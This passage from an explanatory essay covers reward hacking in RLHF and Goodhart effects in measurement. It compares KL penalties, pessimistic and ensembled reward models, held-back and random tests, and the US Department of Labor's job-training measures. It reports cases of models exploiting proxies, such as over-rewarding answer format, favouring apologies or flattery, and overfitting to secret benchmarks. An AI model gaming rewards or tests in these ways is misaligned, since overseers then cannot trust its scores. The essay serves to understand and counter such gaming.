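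Some researchers think KL limits address the wrong problem. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls them "a last-resort hedge", because they limit the damage a bad proxy can do without repairing it. *PIRA* (2025) says they often leave some of a model's potential unused. Several recent large training runs have used no KL penalty, including one that used fixed rules to reward reasoning. A rule that checks an answer is harder to fool than a learned reward model, but it can still reward the wrong thing. In an experiment from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small model earned rewards for both the format and the correctness of its answers to school mathematics problems. Without any restraint, it focused too much on format, and its accuracy suffered.

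That paper's alternative to a KL penalty steers training away from points where small changes to the model would change the reward sharply. It usually worked better than the penalty, especially with weak reward models. Another approach makes the reward model pessimistic, so that it gives low scores to unfamiliar answers. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a chatbot trained with a pessimistic reward model needed no KL penalty, while one trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty.

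Developers can also average the scores of several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from using a proxy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, provided that their errors cancel out on average. Suppose each model misjudges long answers by about one point at random, and all of them also overrate long answers by half a point. Averaging 100 models cuts the random error to about a tenth of a point, but training can still exploit the shared error, which stays at half a point. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles work better when their members differ in their initial training and not just in the final stage, but that all members still share some failures.

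New human comparisons can correct shared errors if they use the chatbot's current answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and proposes updating it as the chatbot changes.

### Where to stop

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could locate the peak because they had a gold model to consult. A developer doesn't have one, and would train on it if it did. The proxy's score doesn't show where the peak is, because it generally keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. Testing the reward model on spare comparisons collected before training isn't enough either, since its worst errors involve answers that the chatbot wasn't yet giving. Someone therefore has to judge the trained chatbot's answers at several distances from the original model.

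The developer doesn't need to find the exact peak. In the first example, the reward is 2.4 at both d = 4 and d = 6, only 4% below its maximum, but it drops to 1.6 at d = 8. If experts compare 200 pairs of answers from the current and original versions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is too large to locate the peak but small enough to detect a steep fall.

The judges' ratings must also reflect the goal better than the preferences that trained the reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any gap between what people choose and what they really want. Raters who enjoy flattery will keep approving of it, however many ratings the developer collects. Asking people months later whether a model's advice worked out would be a better check, but the developer may not be able to wait that long.

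### Signals kept for checking

A check is independent only while nobody trains on it. OpenAI's user tests of GPT-4o were no longer independent, and neither was the written reasoning that Google accidentally penalised during training.

A model doesn't learn from a signal that is kept for checking. This hardly matters when data is plentiful. Under Aouad and colleagues' law, a developer that sets aside 60,000 of its 300,000 comparisons loses less than 1% of the achievable gain. The loss is much larger when an entire kind of evidence is set aside. If a vendor uses security specialists' reports only to check its coding assistant, the assistant may keep producing faults that the reports could have trained it to avoid. The vendor can still look for the cause, perhaps insecure examples in the training data, fix it, and see whether the reports improve.

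Even this puts some pressure on the check. If the vendor saves 20 versions of the assistant and releases the specialists' favorite, that choice uses only slightly more information than four coin tosses provide, while training on the specialists' reports could use far more. But a vendor that makes such choices every week for years will gradually fit its products to the specialists' blind spots. Developers therefore do best to train on plentiful signals and protect those they couldn't easily replace.

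### Held-back tests and random checks

Keeping test items secret prevents people from preparing for those specific items. Manheim notes that this works only if people understand the goal, as pupils do when they know the syllabus but not the exam questions. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect the tests the way OpenAI's engineers inspected SWE-bench Verified. Whoever holds the items may also have reasons to leak them.

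Secret tests become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks them. Suppose the vendor submits 50 equally good versions of its assistant to the software company's 400 secret bugs, and each has a true pass rate of 65%. Each score has a standard error of 2.4 points, so if chance affects the scores independently, the best of the 50 will be about 70% on average. The company can limit the number of submissions or write new tests for the final decision. Manheim recommends using secret metrics once and then changing them, which means paying for new ones.

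Random checks reduce the incentive to prepare for a particular test. Courty and Marschke suggest recording trainees' employment on a random date within a fixed period. A centre that knows the date in advance can score a success by finding a trainee a job for that week alone. If the date is chosen at random from a 26-week period, a one-week job has only about a 4% chance of counting, so the centre does better to aim for lasting work. Tax authorities audit people at random for similar reasons.

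The drawback is that the results are noisier. If the software company tests each assistant on 100 bugs drawn at random from a large pool, the standard error doubles from 2.4 points to 4.8. People may also find it unfair that two equally good workers can get different results.

### Revising the job-training measures

Arrangements that reduce the pressure on a metric don't last forever, because people learn how the metric works. The Department of Labor, for example, revised its job-training measures several times.

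| Period | What the department measured | How centres responded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1982 act | Jobs on the day a centre closed a case | Left some cases open for two or three years |
| Under the 1982 act | The same, but centres had to close a case after 90 days without training | Waited up to 90 days for jobless trainees to find work |
| From 1990 | Work and earnings in the three months after closure | Supported trainees for three months, then stopped |
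| From 2000 | Work six months after training, changes in earnings, and trainees' and employers' satisfaction | Not yet known in 2003 |

The 90-day rule left centres room for gaming. Reported employment rates would have been about 20% lower if centres had recorded trainees' status on the day training finished. The centres that gamed the rule most produced the smallest gains in earnings. Courty and Marschke conclude that timing their reports took centres' resources away from training, though weaker centres may have had more reason to game the rule.

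After the 1990 change, nine of the 11 administrators who answered a survey question about it said their staff had begun tracking people until the three-month check. Some centres paid for childcare or transport, or urged employers to keep people on. These efforts could help someone settle into a job, but no centre reported contacting anyone after the third month.

In 1990 the department also dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed in a job, because it had discouraged longer training. Courty and Marschke see these changes as learning by trial and error. Politics may also have contributed, since firms that sold classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure.

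Later measures had problems too. People's earnings often dip just before they enter training, so comparing earnings before and after would show an improvement even if the training were useless. Only an experiment could measure the training's effect. The government ran one at 16 of the more than 620 centres, which took seven years and cost more than $21 million.

The department also couldn't have avoided the revisions by choosing better measures at the start, because designers can't see how people will game a measure until people try to. In *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, Marschke and Courty (2002) tested whether a measure's correlation with an organisation's true goal changes once the measure carries rewards, and found some evidence that it does.

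### When to replace a measure

The department acted only after it had seen gaming. Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Learning to Game the System*, show that it can be better to act before gaming appears. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and each performance measure is more sensitive to one of them. At first nobody knows which one, but a worker who neglects a task without getting caught finds out. If the employer sometimes replaces the measure at random, that knowledge may soon be useless, so the worker has less reason to experiment. When people learn a measure's weaknesses just by doing the job, it can be better to keep the measure for a fixed period and then replace it. Li and colleagues think the department's approach fits this second case. If replacement costs too much, or the worker already has enough reason to work honestly, the employer should leave the measure alone.

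AI benchmarks also need replacing because models improve until the tests no longer distinguish between the best ones. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2026 analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had largely reached this point. These included 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so a new benchmark isn't necessarily useful. LiveBench draws its questions from recent sources to reduce the chance that models have trained on them.

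Each time a test is replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. Suppose the software company's old assistant scored 65% on the original 400 bugs, and a new assistant scores 62% on 400 fresh ones. The company can't tell whether the new assistant is worse until it runs the old one on the fresh bugs too. If the old assistant scores 55% there, the new one is seven points better. This comparison takes an extra round of testing, and the company can make it only while the old assistant is still available.

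A company that expects to revise its measures should therefore keep the underlying records. If the job-training centres had recorded, for each week after training, whether each trainee was working, the department could have calculated the three-month and six-month measures for the same people and continued both series. Collecting those records would have cost more, and the old series would still have needed careful interpretation, because centres no longer had a reason to raise it.
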